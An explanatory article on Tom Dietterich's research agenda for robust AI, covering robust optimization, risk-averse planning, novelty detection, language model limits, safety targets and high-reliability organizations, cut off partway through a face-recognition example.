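# Tom Dietterich's "Steps Toward Robust AI" and its research agenda

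## What did Dietterich mean by robust AI, and how can a system tolerate errors in its model?

Thomas G. Dietterich is a professor emeritus of computer science at Oregon State University and a pioneer of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples. He edited the journal *Machine Learning* from 1992 to 1998, was the founding president of the International Machine Learning Society, and has drawn many of his research problems from ecology. He was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) from 2014 to 2016. In his 2016 presidential address, he asked how an AI system can act safely when its model of the world is wrong or incomplete. *AI Magazine* published the address in 2017 as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*.

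The title adds "Robust" to "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", an essay that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1959. Minsky had died shortly before the address. Dietterich also borrowed Minsky's complaint that almost any error stops an ordinary computer program, while a person whose first method fails usually has another one to try.

The share of words that Google's speech recognizer got wrong fell from 23 percent in 2013 to 8 percent in 2015, and image recognition had made similar gains. Dietterich worried about where this success would lead, arguing that AI was not yet robust enough for the high-stakes uses that companies and governments were preparing. These included self-driving cars, surgical robots, stock trading, control of the power grid and autonomous weapons (which he wanted a treaty to ban). Mistakes in advertising or film recommendations do little harm, but a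 mistake in any of these uses can kill people or do enormous financial damage, and some of the systems run too fast for a person to step in.

Robustness here means staying safe and successful despite errors, attacks and changes in the world. Dietterich lists five things that a high-stakes system has to withstand:

- mistakes by its human operators;
- misspecified goals, such as an order to reach the airport as soon as possible, which a car could carry out literally by running over pedestrians;
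- cyberattacks;
- errors in its model of the world;
- aspects of the world that its model leaves out.

The address treats only the last two, which it discusses as known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are uncertain aspects of the world that the model represents and can reason about, such as the chance that the car ahead will brake. Unknown unknowns are missing from the model. Dietterich offers four techniques for each, and those for known unknowns have a firmer mathematical basis.

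### Why no model is complete

Dietterich gives two reasons why engineers cannot build a complete model. One, an old result of AI research, is that nobody can list every precondition of an action, which is called the qualification problem. For example, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts to start, but there must also be no potato in the tail pipe. Nobody can list all of an action's consequences either, which is called the ramification problem.

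The other reason is that a complete model would be a bad thing to learn from data. Dietterich condenses learning theory into a rule:

$$\text{error rate} \propto \frac{\text{model complexity}}{\text{training data size}}$$

If the complexity doubles, the program needs twice as much data to keep its error the same. A model of everything would need more data than anyone could collect. In the slides of a 2017 lecture on the same theme, *Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich calls the rule the fundamental theorem of machine learning and concludes, "We must deliberately oversimplify our models!" The address presents it only as a rough summary, which is fairer, because the rule does not specify how to measure complexity. Every AI system has to act on a model that is partly wrong and incomplete.

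Dietterich describes the history of AI as a slow approach to this problem. Until about 1984, researchers studied fully known worlds such as chess. From about 1980, they used probability to handle known unknowns. In his account, a third period, focused on unknown unknowns, had begun by the time he wrote.

Computer scientists like to state a problem as an optimization, in which they define a score and find the option that maximizes it. This makes errors in the model more harmful. The best option often lies on the boundary of the feasible region, the set of options that the constraints allow, and Dietterich points out that the model is most likely to be wrong there. Several disciplines have found this effect separately. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of the mathematics of planning under uncertain probabilities, lists its names, including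 the optimizer's curse, error maximization and overfitting. For example, if a planner compares a hundred routes using slightly inaccurate estimates of travel time, the route with the lowest estimate is probably one whose time was underestimated. A more thorough search only finds larger underestimates.

Evolution, by contrast, keeps whatever survives, and living things carry spare copies of genes and alternative metabolic pathways that strict optimization would remove. Dietterich found this suggestive, but his techniques for known unknowns still use optimization, with a changed objective.

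### An adversary with a budget

Robust optimization starts from an ordinary problem: choose $x_1$ and $x_2$ to maximize a score $J$, subject to $ax_1 + bx_2 \le r$ and $cx_1 + dx_2 \le s$. Suppose the planner is unsure of the six numbers $a$ to $s$. It can imagine an adversary who picks the worst values within some range, and then choose the plan that does best against that adversary. Such plans are safe and often very poor, because an adversary who can spoil everything at once leaves little worth having. The remedy is a perturbation budget $B$, which limits the adversary's total tampering:

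$$\max_{x_1,x_2}\ \min_{\delta_a,\dots,\delta_s}\ J(x_1,x_2;\delta_a,\dots,\delta_s)$$

subject to

$$(a+\delta_a)x_1+(b+\delta_b)x_2\le r+\delta_r,\qquad (c+\delta_c)x_1+(d+\delta_d)x_2\le s+\delta_s,$$

$$\delta_a\in U_a,\ \dots,\ \delta_s\in U_s,\qquad \sum_i|\delta_i|\le B.$$

Each $\delta$ is a change to one number and each $U$ is the range allowed for it. (Dietterich prints the last sum without the absolute value signs, but the budget has to count reductions as well as increases.)

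For example, a ship can carry 120 tons of two kinds of crate. The manifest lists every crate at 1 ton, so if it is right, the best load is 120 crates, in any mix. But crates of either kind might really weigh as much as 1.5 tons each. If the captain guards against both kinds being that heavy, the ship takes 80 crates. If the captain instead sets an error budget, assuming that the per-crate errors for the two kinds add up to at most 0.5 tons, the best load is 48 of each kind, or 96 crates. A ship full of one kind would be exposed to the whole error and could again take only 80.

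Dietterich notes that when linear constraints define the ranges, the budgeted problem is still a linear program, which computers solve easily. The mathematics does not determine $B$, so he suggests solving the problem for many values of $B$ and seeing how much the score drops with each increase in safety. A person then chooses the value.

Kuhn and colleagues trace the worst-case approach to a 1973 paper by Soyster and say it was long neglected before being revived in the late 1990s. In much recent work, the adversary chooses a probability distribution from a set of plausible ones, often all those within some distance of the observed data. That distance limits the adversary as the budget does, and researchers can shrink it as they collect more data.

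### Regularization as hidden robustness

Learning is an optimization too. The program searches for a hypothesis $h$ whose predictions on the training examples have the smallest total loss, a measure of how badly they miss. A flexible hypothesis can memorize the examples and then fail on new ones. Regularization, the standard remedy, adds a penalty for complexity:

$$\min_h\ \sum_i L(h(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\lVert h\rVert$$

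A larger $\lambda$ forces a simpler hypothesis. Practitioners usually set it by trying several values on data that they held back from training.

A linear support vector machine divides two classes of points with a flat boundary and assigns a loss to every point that lies on the wrong side or too close. Although this formula contains no adversary, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the regularized problem has the same solution as an unregularized one in which an adversary can move the training points by a total distance of at most $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ sets how much perturbation the classifier is trained to withstand.

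To sketch the proof, let $w$ be the weights that define the boundary. Moving a point by a distance $d$ raises its loss by at most $d\lVert w\rVert$, so an adversary whose movements total at most $\lambda$ can add at most $\lambda\lVert w\rVert$ to the loss. If at least one point already lies on the wrong side, the adversary can apply all the movement to that point and add exactly $\lambda\lVert w\rVert$, which is the penalty term. The theorem therefore needs a condition that the address omits, which is that no flat boundary separates the training data perfectly. When one does, some of the movement can be wasted on points well inside the correct side, and the penalty overstates the damage. If the adversary could instead move each of $m$ points by $\lambda$, the penalty would be $m$ times larger, and Xu and colleagues reject that version as far too conservative.

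Dietterich wrote in his lecture slides that regularization "can be" equivalent to robust optimization, and later results support that caution. Many of them measure the adversary's changes by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) extends the equivalence to quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile instead of an average, for every order of that distance. It also proves that for orders above 1, no other convex loss function has this property.

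*Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (Bitar, 2024) relates more closely to Dietterich's original complaint. Regret is the difference between a decision's loss and the loss of the best decision in hindsight. Bitar shows that guarding against the worst expected regret adds a penalty that draws the solution toward the "center" of the feasible region as the adversary's reach grows. For these problems, robustness therefore moves the plan away from the boundary where Dietterich said models are least trustworthy.

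### Conditional value at risk

Planning over time usually relies on a Markov decision process. The system observes the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability given by the model. A policy is the rule for choosing actions, and planners normally want the policy with the highest expected total reward. This can go wrong, as in Dietterich's conservation example, where a policy can have a good expected reward even though the species dies out in a quarter of the runs.

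Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 10 percent, rather than all outcomes. In the address's example, optimizing CVaR raises it from 3.06 to 3.94 but sacrifices much of the upside.

For example, policy A might return 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, while policy B always returns 7. A has the higher mean, 9 against 7. But in the worst 20 percent of outcomes, A returns 0 half the time and 10 the other half, so it averages 5. B still averages 7, so a cautious planner picks B.

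An adversary gets to the same numbers by another road. Let the adversary multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 5, provided that the probabilities still add up to 1. Against A, the best move is to raise the chance of a zero from 0.1 to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for the tens and an expected return of 5. Against B there is nothing to do, since a certain 7 is a certain 7 under any weights. The budget of 5 is 1 divided by the worst fraction, 0.2, and the match holds at every level:

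| Perturbation budget | Worst fraction of outcomes | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 50 percent | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 33.3 percent | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 20 percent | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 percent | 0 | 7 |

The better choice changes at a budget of 3. Anyone who suspects that the model understates the chance of failure by more than a factor of three should prefer B.

In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), Chow, Tamar and colleagues proved the general result for decisions made over many steps. Their adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step, and the product of the multipliers along any path may not exceed the budget $\eta$. With a budget of 5, the adversary can double the probability of a bad turn twice (a factor of 4) but not three times (a factor of 8), so it cannot impose the worst case at every step. The expected result under the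 worst such tampering equals the CVaR at the fraction $1/\eta$. The proof lets the adversary set the weight of each whole path, so the multipliers may depend on everything that has happened so far. Dietterich interpreted the result to mean that acting conservatively confers robustness.

The CVaR guarantee covers wrong odds only on events to which the model already gives some probability, because multiplying a probability of zero by 5, or by any other number, leaves zero. Godbout and Durand (2025) state this restriction in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. Suppose that policy B has a small chance of ruin that its designers never thought of. B's score in the table stays at 7 in every row, even at the most cautious setting. An adversary who moves data points, like the one in the support vector theorem, can reach places where no example lay, but only along the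 features that the designers chose to measure.

Chow and colleagues also tested their method, and it did better than their theorem guarantees. A simulated vehicle crossed a grid of 3,312 cells with 80 obstacles. They computed two policies on an accurate map, then shifted each obstacle to a neighboring cell with probability 0.5. Over 400 runs, the policy that optimized the average outcome failed more than 120 times. The policy that optimized the worst 11 percent of outcomes failed 5 times, and its routes on successful runs were about 4 percent less efficient. The theorem covers only errors that multiply the model's transition probabilities, and no multiplier can put a collision in a cell where the model had none, as a shifted obstacle does. The cautious policy probably did well because it kept the vehicle away from obstacles, which also helps when they have moved.

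The algorithm that Chow and colleagues proposed for finding the best CVaR policy is flawed. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) gave a simple counterexample in which it returns an inferior policy, however fine the calculation. A real policy has to be fixed before the imagined adversary spends the budget, but the algorithm in effect picks each action after seeing how the adversary has spent it, so its estimates are too optimistic. Many later methods had copied this step. The equality between CVaR and robustness still holds, and the method for scoring a policy remains valid when the policy's actions do not depend on the adversary's choices. Godbout and Durand later constructed a problem in which no single policy of the kind the algorithm seeks is best at all levels of caution, and they advise practitioners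 to train a separate policy for the level they want.

Robust inference, the last of the four techniques, gets less space in the address and is not based on a single theorem. One version treats the model's parameters as uncertain and draws many plausible sets of them, so that a decision can be checked against every set. Another, the credal network, calculates with a set of probability distributions instead of one. Dietterich also describes a diagnosis method by Adnan Darwiche and collaborators, which picks the test most likely to yield a diagnosis that further tests would not change.

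### Searching a simulator for failures

Dietterich's earlier talks presented the adversary in equations, but by 2025 he was using an example from traffic. In the slides for an April lecture, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), he criticizes training on whatever data happen to be available, because nothing then guarantees that the data cover the dangerous cases. He wants engineers to search for those cases. His main example is AdvSim, a program that searches a simulator for traffic scenarios that make a self-driving system fail.

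*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) starts from a recorded scene. The program selects a nearby vehicle and changes its acceleration and steering within physical limits. It then recomputes what the self-driving car's laser scanner would have detected, runs the complete driving system, and scores the plan for collisions and other faults. After many tries, it keeps the worst scene. The altered vehicle may not block the path that the human driver took, so a safe path always exists. These limits serve as the perturbation budget, and the designer responds to the adversary by retraining on the scenes the search finds.

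The slides report a "376% increase in collisions" for P3, the driving system under test, but the increase is actually 276 percent. In the original paper, the share of scenes with a collision within five seconds rises from 8.5 to 32.0 percent, so the new figure is 376 percent of the old one. The slides correctly give the figure after retraining as 17.7 percent, but they omit a comparison in the paper. Wang and colleagues also gave P3 extra training on difficult scenes from real recordings, without any generated scenes, and this alone reduced collisions in the adversarial scenes to 21.1 percent. Roughly three quarters of the improvement was therefore available without AdvSim. On the unaltered scenes, the two methods were about equal, at 7.3 percent with generated scenes and 7.0 percent without.

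None of these percentages is a rate of accidents on the road. The researchers had selected scenes with close interactions, and the test was open-loop, meaning P3 planned five seconds of driving from one second of data and could not react as the other vehicles moved. Each scene was also tailored to the system being tested. P3 collided in only 6.8 to 14.0 percent of the scenes built against three other driving systems. Dietterich warns that the adversarial rate far exceeds what normal driving would produce, and he proposes estimating real risk by weighting each simulated failure by how likely it is in ordinary operation. He leaves open how much further rounds of search and retraining would help. More rounds would not widen the search, because AdvSim changes how the vehicles in a recorded scene move and cannot add anything its simulator cannot represent.

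## How can a system cope with what its model leaves out?

An adversary with a budget can only distort what the model already contains, so Dietterich offers four other ideas for handling unknown unknowns: detect when the model has failed, build a causal model, keep several methods in reserve, and expand the model. Much of his later research was on detection.

### Detecting that the model has failed

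Learning theory gives guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Dietterich ran into this limitation while working on freshwater streams. Scientists judge a stream's health partly by the insects living in it, and an expert has to identify every insect in a sample, which is slow. His group trained a vision system on photographs of 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies. It did well on the test images, but a real net also brings up leaves, twigs, worms and insects from other groups.

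The system was bound to misname all of these because it had learned only the boundaries between the 54 groups, which divide the space of all possible images into 54 regions. A photograph of a twig has to fall in one of those regions, so it gets the name of an insect. The researchers tried rejecting answers in which the system had low confidence, hoping that strange objects would fall near a boundary. Some did, but at the setting where the two error rates were equal, the system rejected more than 20 percent of the known insects and accepted more than 20 percent of the novel objects.

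Their next design put an anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector scores how much each input differs from the training examples, and the classifier receives only inputs that score below a threshold. This is a form of novelty detection, which means recognizing inputs that belong to no category in the training data. The group tried it on images of letters, training the detector on A and B and treating C to Z as novel. The detector did better than a method based on the classifier's confidence, but to miss fewer than 5 percent of the novel letters, it had to reject 50 percent of the As and Bs.

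False alarms matter more in operation than in the laboratory. Researchers typically test detectors on equal numbers of known and novel items, as *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains, but novel objects are rare on a road. Suppose one object in a thousand is novel, and a detector catches 95 percent of the novel objects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the known ones. Among 100,000 objects, it raises 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. If a car braked at every alarm, about 98 percent of those brakings would be responses to false alarms.

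The task is easier for a system that can wait. Change-point detection compares the latest batch of inputs with the batch before it and raises an alarm if they differ too much. This method could reveal that a camera lens has become dirty. But the alarm comes late, and the method would not help a car that meets a single strange object.

### What a guarantee requires

Liu, Dietterich and colleagues found a way to guarantee a detection rate, in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018). Their method needs two samples: a clean one that contains only known categories, and an unlabeled one from the field in which some fraction $\alpha$ of the items is novel. Let $F(s)$ be the share of items whose anomaly score is at most $s$. Then

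$$F_{\text{field}}(s)=(1-\alpha)\,F_{\text{known}}(s)+\alpha\,F_{\text{novel}}(s).$$

The researchers can estimate the first two shares from the samples. If they also know $\alpha$, or an upper limit on it, they can solve for the third and choose a threshold that misses few novel items. For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, and 87 percent of the field sample and 95 percent of the clean sample score below 5. The share of novel items below 5 is then (0.87 − 0.9 × 0.95) / 0.1, or 15 percent, and a threshold of 5 would miss these items.

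The method needs a lot of data because it divides by $\alpha$. An error of one percentage point in the estimate for the field sample becomes a ten-point error in the answer in this example, and would become a hundred-point error if only 1 percent of items were novel. In tests with 1 percent novel items, the basic version of the method caught 72 percent of them from samples of 100 and 91 percent from samples of 10,000. With the larger samples, it wrongly rejected 3 percent of the known items. The sample size listed for the formal guarantee in that case was about 11.6 million.

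The guarantee also covers only the kinds of novelty that appear in the field sample, and this limitation remains. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), whose committee included Dietterich, notes that any estimate of a novelty detector's accuracy assumes that the novelties used to test it are representative of future ones. Nobody can check this assumption before the system is in use.

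Familiar objects can cause trouble too, when fog or a shaking camera changes how they look. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test called ImageNet-C by adding such corruptions to a standard collection of photographs. Most robustness research at the time instead used worst-case changes chosen by an adversary. Image classifiers had become far more accurate between AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012, and the later ResNet family, but their relative robustness had barely changed, meaning that corruption raised the newer networks' error rates by about as much as the older ones'. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found ways to improve robustness. One was an adversarial defense that attackers had already learned to bypass, but that still gave substantial protection against everyday perturbations.

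ImageNet-C made this kind of robustness measurable, but only for damage that a program can add to a picture. In 2025, the National Academies committee warned that simple changes to an image often fail to capture real shifts, such as a change in the weather, and it still counted these shifts among the main obstacles to safe use.

### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2022 Dietterich and Guyer proposed an explanation for how deep networks detect novelty and how they miss it. Classical anomaly detectors look for outliers, which are inputs far from all the training examples, but a deep network often doesn't represent novel inputs as outliers. In his 2025 lecture, Dietterich showed evidence of this from a network trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network converts each image into 384 numbers, the coordinates of a point in an abstract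 space. Training had moved the known classes outward from the center of that space. When the experimenters gave the network images from the other four classes, most stayed near the center, and the rest landed among the known classes.

Dietterich and Guyer concluded that these networks detect the absence of familiar features rather than novelty itself, a view called the familiarity hypothesis. A novel image usually triggers few of the features the network has learned, so the network responds weakly for every known class. One common score, the highest probability the classifier gives to any known class, is then low. The hypothesis predicts a dangerous kind of failure. If a strange animal stands next to a parked car, the car supplies many familiar features, and the network may never flag the animal.

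The features are missing because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its training classes apart. The National Academies committee calls such networks "lazy" for this reason. A network that separates apples from bananas by shape doesn't have to represent color, so it treats a blue apple like any other apple. No threshold can fix this, because the features don't contain the information that would reveal the novelty.

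The obvious remedy is to learn more features. Foundation models are large networks trained on very broad data, and Dietterich credits vision models of this type with major improvements in anomaly detection. His example is a Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel in the middle. Even if a foundation model's training data included no Onewheels, the model should have the features to represent one as different from a bicycle or a skateboard. He adds that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. Even the broadest training data may lack the variation needed to learn a feature that later matters. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) reviewed detection techniques for use in safety assurance, and they treat the problem as one that lasts throughout a system's life.

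### Causal models and portfolios

A learned correlation can hold in one place and fail in another. The National Academies report describes a classifier that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background, a cue that is missing when a bear is on grass. Dietterich recommended causal models, which describe what happens when someone intervenes in the world, because they carry over better to new settings. If researchers know which variables are causes and which are merely correlated, their predictions can hold in a new setting as long as the causes stay the same. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim had worked out formal conditions for carrying predictions over in this way.

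Learning the causes is harder because it often takes controlled interventions, which the National Academies committee notes may be difficult in safety-critical settings. For example, an engineer cannot provoke crashes on a public road to learn why they happen.

The next idea is to use a portfolio of methods, which follows Minsky's remark that a person usually has another method to try. Dietterich's main example is SATzilla, a program that combines several solvers for satisfiability problems. In these problems, the task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list. SATzilla first runs two solvers for a few seconds each, which solves roughly half the problems. If both fail, it measures 48 features of the problem, and a trained classifier uses them to choose one of seven solvers for the remaining time.

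SATzilla solved 92 percent of a collection of 1,490 problems, with a limit of 20 minutes each, while the best single solver managed 80 percent. A selector that always picked the best solver would have solved all of them, so SATzilla missed the other 8 percent because of poor choices and the time spent making them.

Machine learning has long used ensembles, which average or vote over many models, but they lack SATzilla's main advantage, which is that anyone can check a solver's solution by putting the proposed values back into the conditions. There is no such test for an image classifier's labels. If 50 networks all learned the same 54 groups of insects, they could all assign a twig to the same group.

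Dietterich also wanted systems to understand one concept in several ways. In an example he borrowed from Minsky, a child can define a toy arch by its structure, as two upright blocks with a third on top, or by its effect, as something that makes you change hands when you push a toy car through it. A system with both definitions might recognize an unusual arch that meets only one. He thought nearly all AI systems of the time understood things in only one way.

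### Language models as a test of expanding the model

Nobody can build a model of everything, but Dietterich complained that existing systems had "a model of almost nothing." He pointed to efforts such as CYC, a hand-built store of common sense, and the knowledge graphs behind web search, which link millions of objects by their relationships. He warned that every addition may introduce an error, and that reasoning can spread the error until the larger model is worse than the original. Search companies could cope because millions of daily user queries exposed the mistakes.

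Large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of it, have since tested this idea on a scale that he did not discuss in 2016. In the lecture *What's Wrong with Large Language Models*, Dietterich (2024) called them the first broadly knowledgeable AI systems, but argued that they are the wrong kind of system because they are statistical models of knowledge bases rather than knowledge bases. He gave the example of a database that lists four executives, three in California and one in Oregon. A query about where Karen Lynch works returns "unknown" because she is not in the database. A statistical model of the same data returns California, with a probability of 75 percent. The correct answer is Rhode Island. The example applies to unknown unknowns because the statistical model fills a gap in its knowledge with a plausible guess.

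Dietterich proposed a modular system. One part would handle language, while a separate knowledge graph would hold facts that people could inspect, correct and trace to a source. Other parts would plan, reason, record past events and monitor the system. This design would make errors easier to find and remove, which addresses his 2016 warning. He admitted that a knowledge graph represents a single account of the world as true, although people disagree about it, and that general rules and actions are hard to express in one.

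He went further in an interview with Tom Mitchell, another pioneer of machine learning, on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning* podcast. The episode, *The Chaotic Evolution of the Field with Tom Dietterich*, came out on March 9, 2026. Dietterich said that language models mostly interpolate, filling in between their training examples rather than learning rules that hold beyond them. He recalled asking the statistician Leo Breiman, around 1998, when it is safe to extrapolate beyond the data, and Breiman answered, "Don't." As evidence that language models mostly interpolate, Dietterich said they could state the rules of chess perfectly and then make illegal moves. He named no model and cited no test, so the remark is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

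Results since then count against the broader claim. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about the limits of approximate computation. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Such a proof is hard to describe as filling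 in between known examples.

A program can check a mathematical proof, but no program can check in the same way whether a shape in the fog on a road is a person. The Unique Games proof has a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. As with SATzilla, a wrong attempt does little harm if a checker can reject it. Dietterich reported a small example of this in 2024. GPT-4 had failed 50 planning problems, but its results on them improved greatly once a program checked each plan and sent back the errors.

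His other criticism concerns whether models can detect gaps in their own knowledge, which neither a proof nor a puzzle score can settle. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview, he granted that a model can reveal some of its uncertainty by giving widely varying answers when asked the same question many times. But models have trouble judging whether they had any relevant training data at all, and they cannot look it up because the data are too large to keep at hand. They also learn from sources such as Reddit without weighing how trustworthy each one is, so they can absorb the errors he warned about in 2016 along with the knowledge. He saw promise in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its open training data let researchers trace answers back to the examples behind them.

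### From 97 percent to one error in a billion

The 2025 National Academies report quantifies how far machine learning falls short. Its committee, chaired by George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, studied physical systems such as cars, medical robots and the power grid, using evidence up to the end of 2024. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes Pappas as saying that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while safety engineers would like an error rate of one in a billion. The report itself uses 97.0 percent, the best accuracy it gives for recognizing objects in ImageNet photographs. That leaves an error rate of 3 percent, which is 30 million times higher than one in a billion.

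The comparison is rough. The 97.0 percent, from a 2019 paper by Tan and Le, is the share of photographs for which the network's five best guesses include the right label. Its first guess is right for 84.3 percent. Also, 97.0 percent is the accuracy of one component, while one in a billion is a target for a whole system, and many misread pictures harm nobody. The committee's main conclusion is that existing machine learning methods cannot close the gap alone, so engineers have to design systems that are safer than their parts. That conclusion does not depend on the exact ratio.

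One remedy is to add redundant sensors, such as radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), that can work when a camera fails. If each sensor missed 3 percent of obstacles and their failures were independent, three sensors would all miss the same obstacle about 27 times in a million, and it would take six to get below one in a billion. Real failures are rarely independent. Heavy rain, for example, can degrade several sensors at once, so redundancy alone is unlikely to be enough.

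The committee therefore also wants each component to report its uncertainty, and the system to act on that uncertainty. If a car cannot identify an object 100 meters ahead, it should slow down and approach carefully, which may let the camera see the object better. If the object is novel and looks able to move, the car should leave a very wide margin around it. This works only if the reported uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that events given a 99 percent probability happen 99 percent of the time. Calibration can fail when conditions change, and training can also harm it. In his 2024 lecture, Dietterich noted that tuning GPT-4 on human ratings of its answers had seriously damaged its calibration.

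Engineers should also state the conditions in which a system is meant to work, known as its operational design domain, and build a detector for when the system has left them. Inside that domain, the National Academies committee wants developers to list the scenarios a system will face and set an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where an error could do more harm. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, so a program can do badly on rare cases as long as it does well on common ones.

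Novel objects will still appear inside the domain, so the committee asks for a novelty detector on every learned component. Collecting data to train one is paradoxical, because once engineers have examples of a novelty, they will usually want to teach the system to recognize it. They can hold back some examples for testing, but the next novelty may be of a different kind.

The report proposes an "outer loop" around the learned system to detect a novelty, work out what it is, collect data on it, retrain the system, and test it again. Frueh quotes Dietterich as saying this will take "both automated and human organizational processes."

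## Why did Dietterich extend the agenda from AI systems to organizations?

People have to run that outer loop, and they can run it badly. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) had already argued that human organizations deploy every AI system, so the people and the AI have to be safe as a unit. Powerful technology magnifies mistakes. He wrote that an angry man with only his fists cannot hurt many people, but one with a machine gun can kill hundreds in a few minutes.

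### Are accidents unavoidable?

The note begins with a dispute among researchers who study accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a response to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents, whatever precautions their operators take. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure sets off others before anyone can work out what is happening.

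*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of management. A tightly coupled system needs central authority because a small mishap can grow quickly, while a complex system needs the local staff who understand the equipment to make decisions. Adding backup equipment may not help, because it makes the system more complex.

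Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others replied by studying organizations that seemed to manage the problem, including nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organizations (HROs), because they ran hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. In 1999 Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld summarized the findings as five attributes, which Dietterich adopted:

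- Preoccupation with failure: staff assume that the system can fail in ways nobody has seen yet. They study near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, and treat a long quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify: managers rotate jobs and hire people with unusual training, so that a team can produce several explanations for an odd event.
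- Sensitivity to operations: a small group follows the whole situation at all times and checks whether known inputs explain what the system is doing.
- Commitment to resilience: teams rehearse surprises and practice combining familiar procedures in new ways.
- Deference to expertise: anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and in a crisis the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

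In *Robust human organizations* (2019), a longer version of the note published by AIhub, Dietterich credits *Army of None*, a 2018 book on autonomous weapons by the defense analyst Paul Scharre, with leading him to this research. The case that interested him most was the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser equipped with Aegis, an autonomous ship defense system. In 1988 the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. In his lecture slides, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich blames both the machine and the crew, because both misidentified the airliner as an attacker despite its transponder signal and the crew armed the system. According to Scharre, the Navy then overhauled its training for Aegis crews and adopted many practices of high-reliability organizations (HROs). Scharre concluded that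 only an HRO can safely use an autonomous weapon.

Dietterich extended this condition to AI in general, stating in his slides that nobody should deploy AI without ensuring that the human organization is highly reliable. For autonomous weapons, which in 2016 he had wanted a treaty to ban, this means that guarantees would have to cover the commanders, the crew and the machine working together, not just the software.

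### Building teams of people and AI

The first of the note's three lessons is that the combined team should have the five attributes. Some of the techniques, such as ensembles of diverse models and planning that limits the worst outcomes, also appeared in the 2016 address. Others concern the people on the team. An AI system should watch its own behavior, its human colleagues and its surroundings for anomalies. It should also keep a model of each team member's knowledge, including its own, so that it can send each problem to the right person. Because unexpected problems require improvisation, Dietterich prefers systems that keep replanning with people over ones that execute a fixed policy.

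One of Dietterich's examples of poor teamwork is Colgan Air flight 3407, which crashed near Buffalo. The autopilot was compensating for ice on the aircraft without the pilots' knowledge. When it could no longer compensate, it returned control to the pilots, who did not understand the situation.

The slides grade how well existing methods performed the tasks of an HRO:

| Task | AI alone | People and AI together |
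|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the situation | A | C |
| Detecting anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explaining them | D | D |
| Improvising a solution | F | D |

Adding people improved only the last grade, and it lowered the first because of poor interfaces and communication. These grades are one researcher's judgments, but they show why Dietterich did not think putting a person in charge would make a system safe.

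Engineers have since applied the five attributes to groups of AI agents. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) draws on them for agent design. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) matches each attribute to a part of its software, which breaks a task into small steps and has several agents answer each one. It equates deference to expertise with consensus among the agents, but a vote gives every agent equal weight, while an HRO lets one well-informed person overrule the rest. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Pfaff comes closer to Dietterich's purpose by arguing that armed forces should look beyond a model's reliability to how well it fits the team of people and machines that uses it.

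### Face recognition at events and on body cameras

The second lesson is to keep AI out of situations where the surrounding organization cannot be reliable. Dietterich's example is face recognition. At 15 public events, the South Wales Police in Britain used it to look for people with outstanding arrest warrants. The system produced 234 correct matches and 2,451 false ones, so the share of alarms that were false was

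$$\frac{2451}{2451+234}\approx 91.3\%.$$

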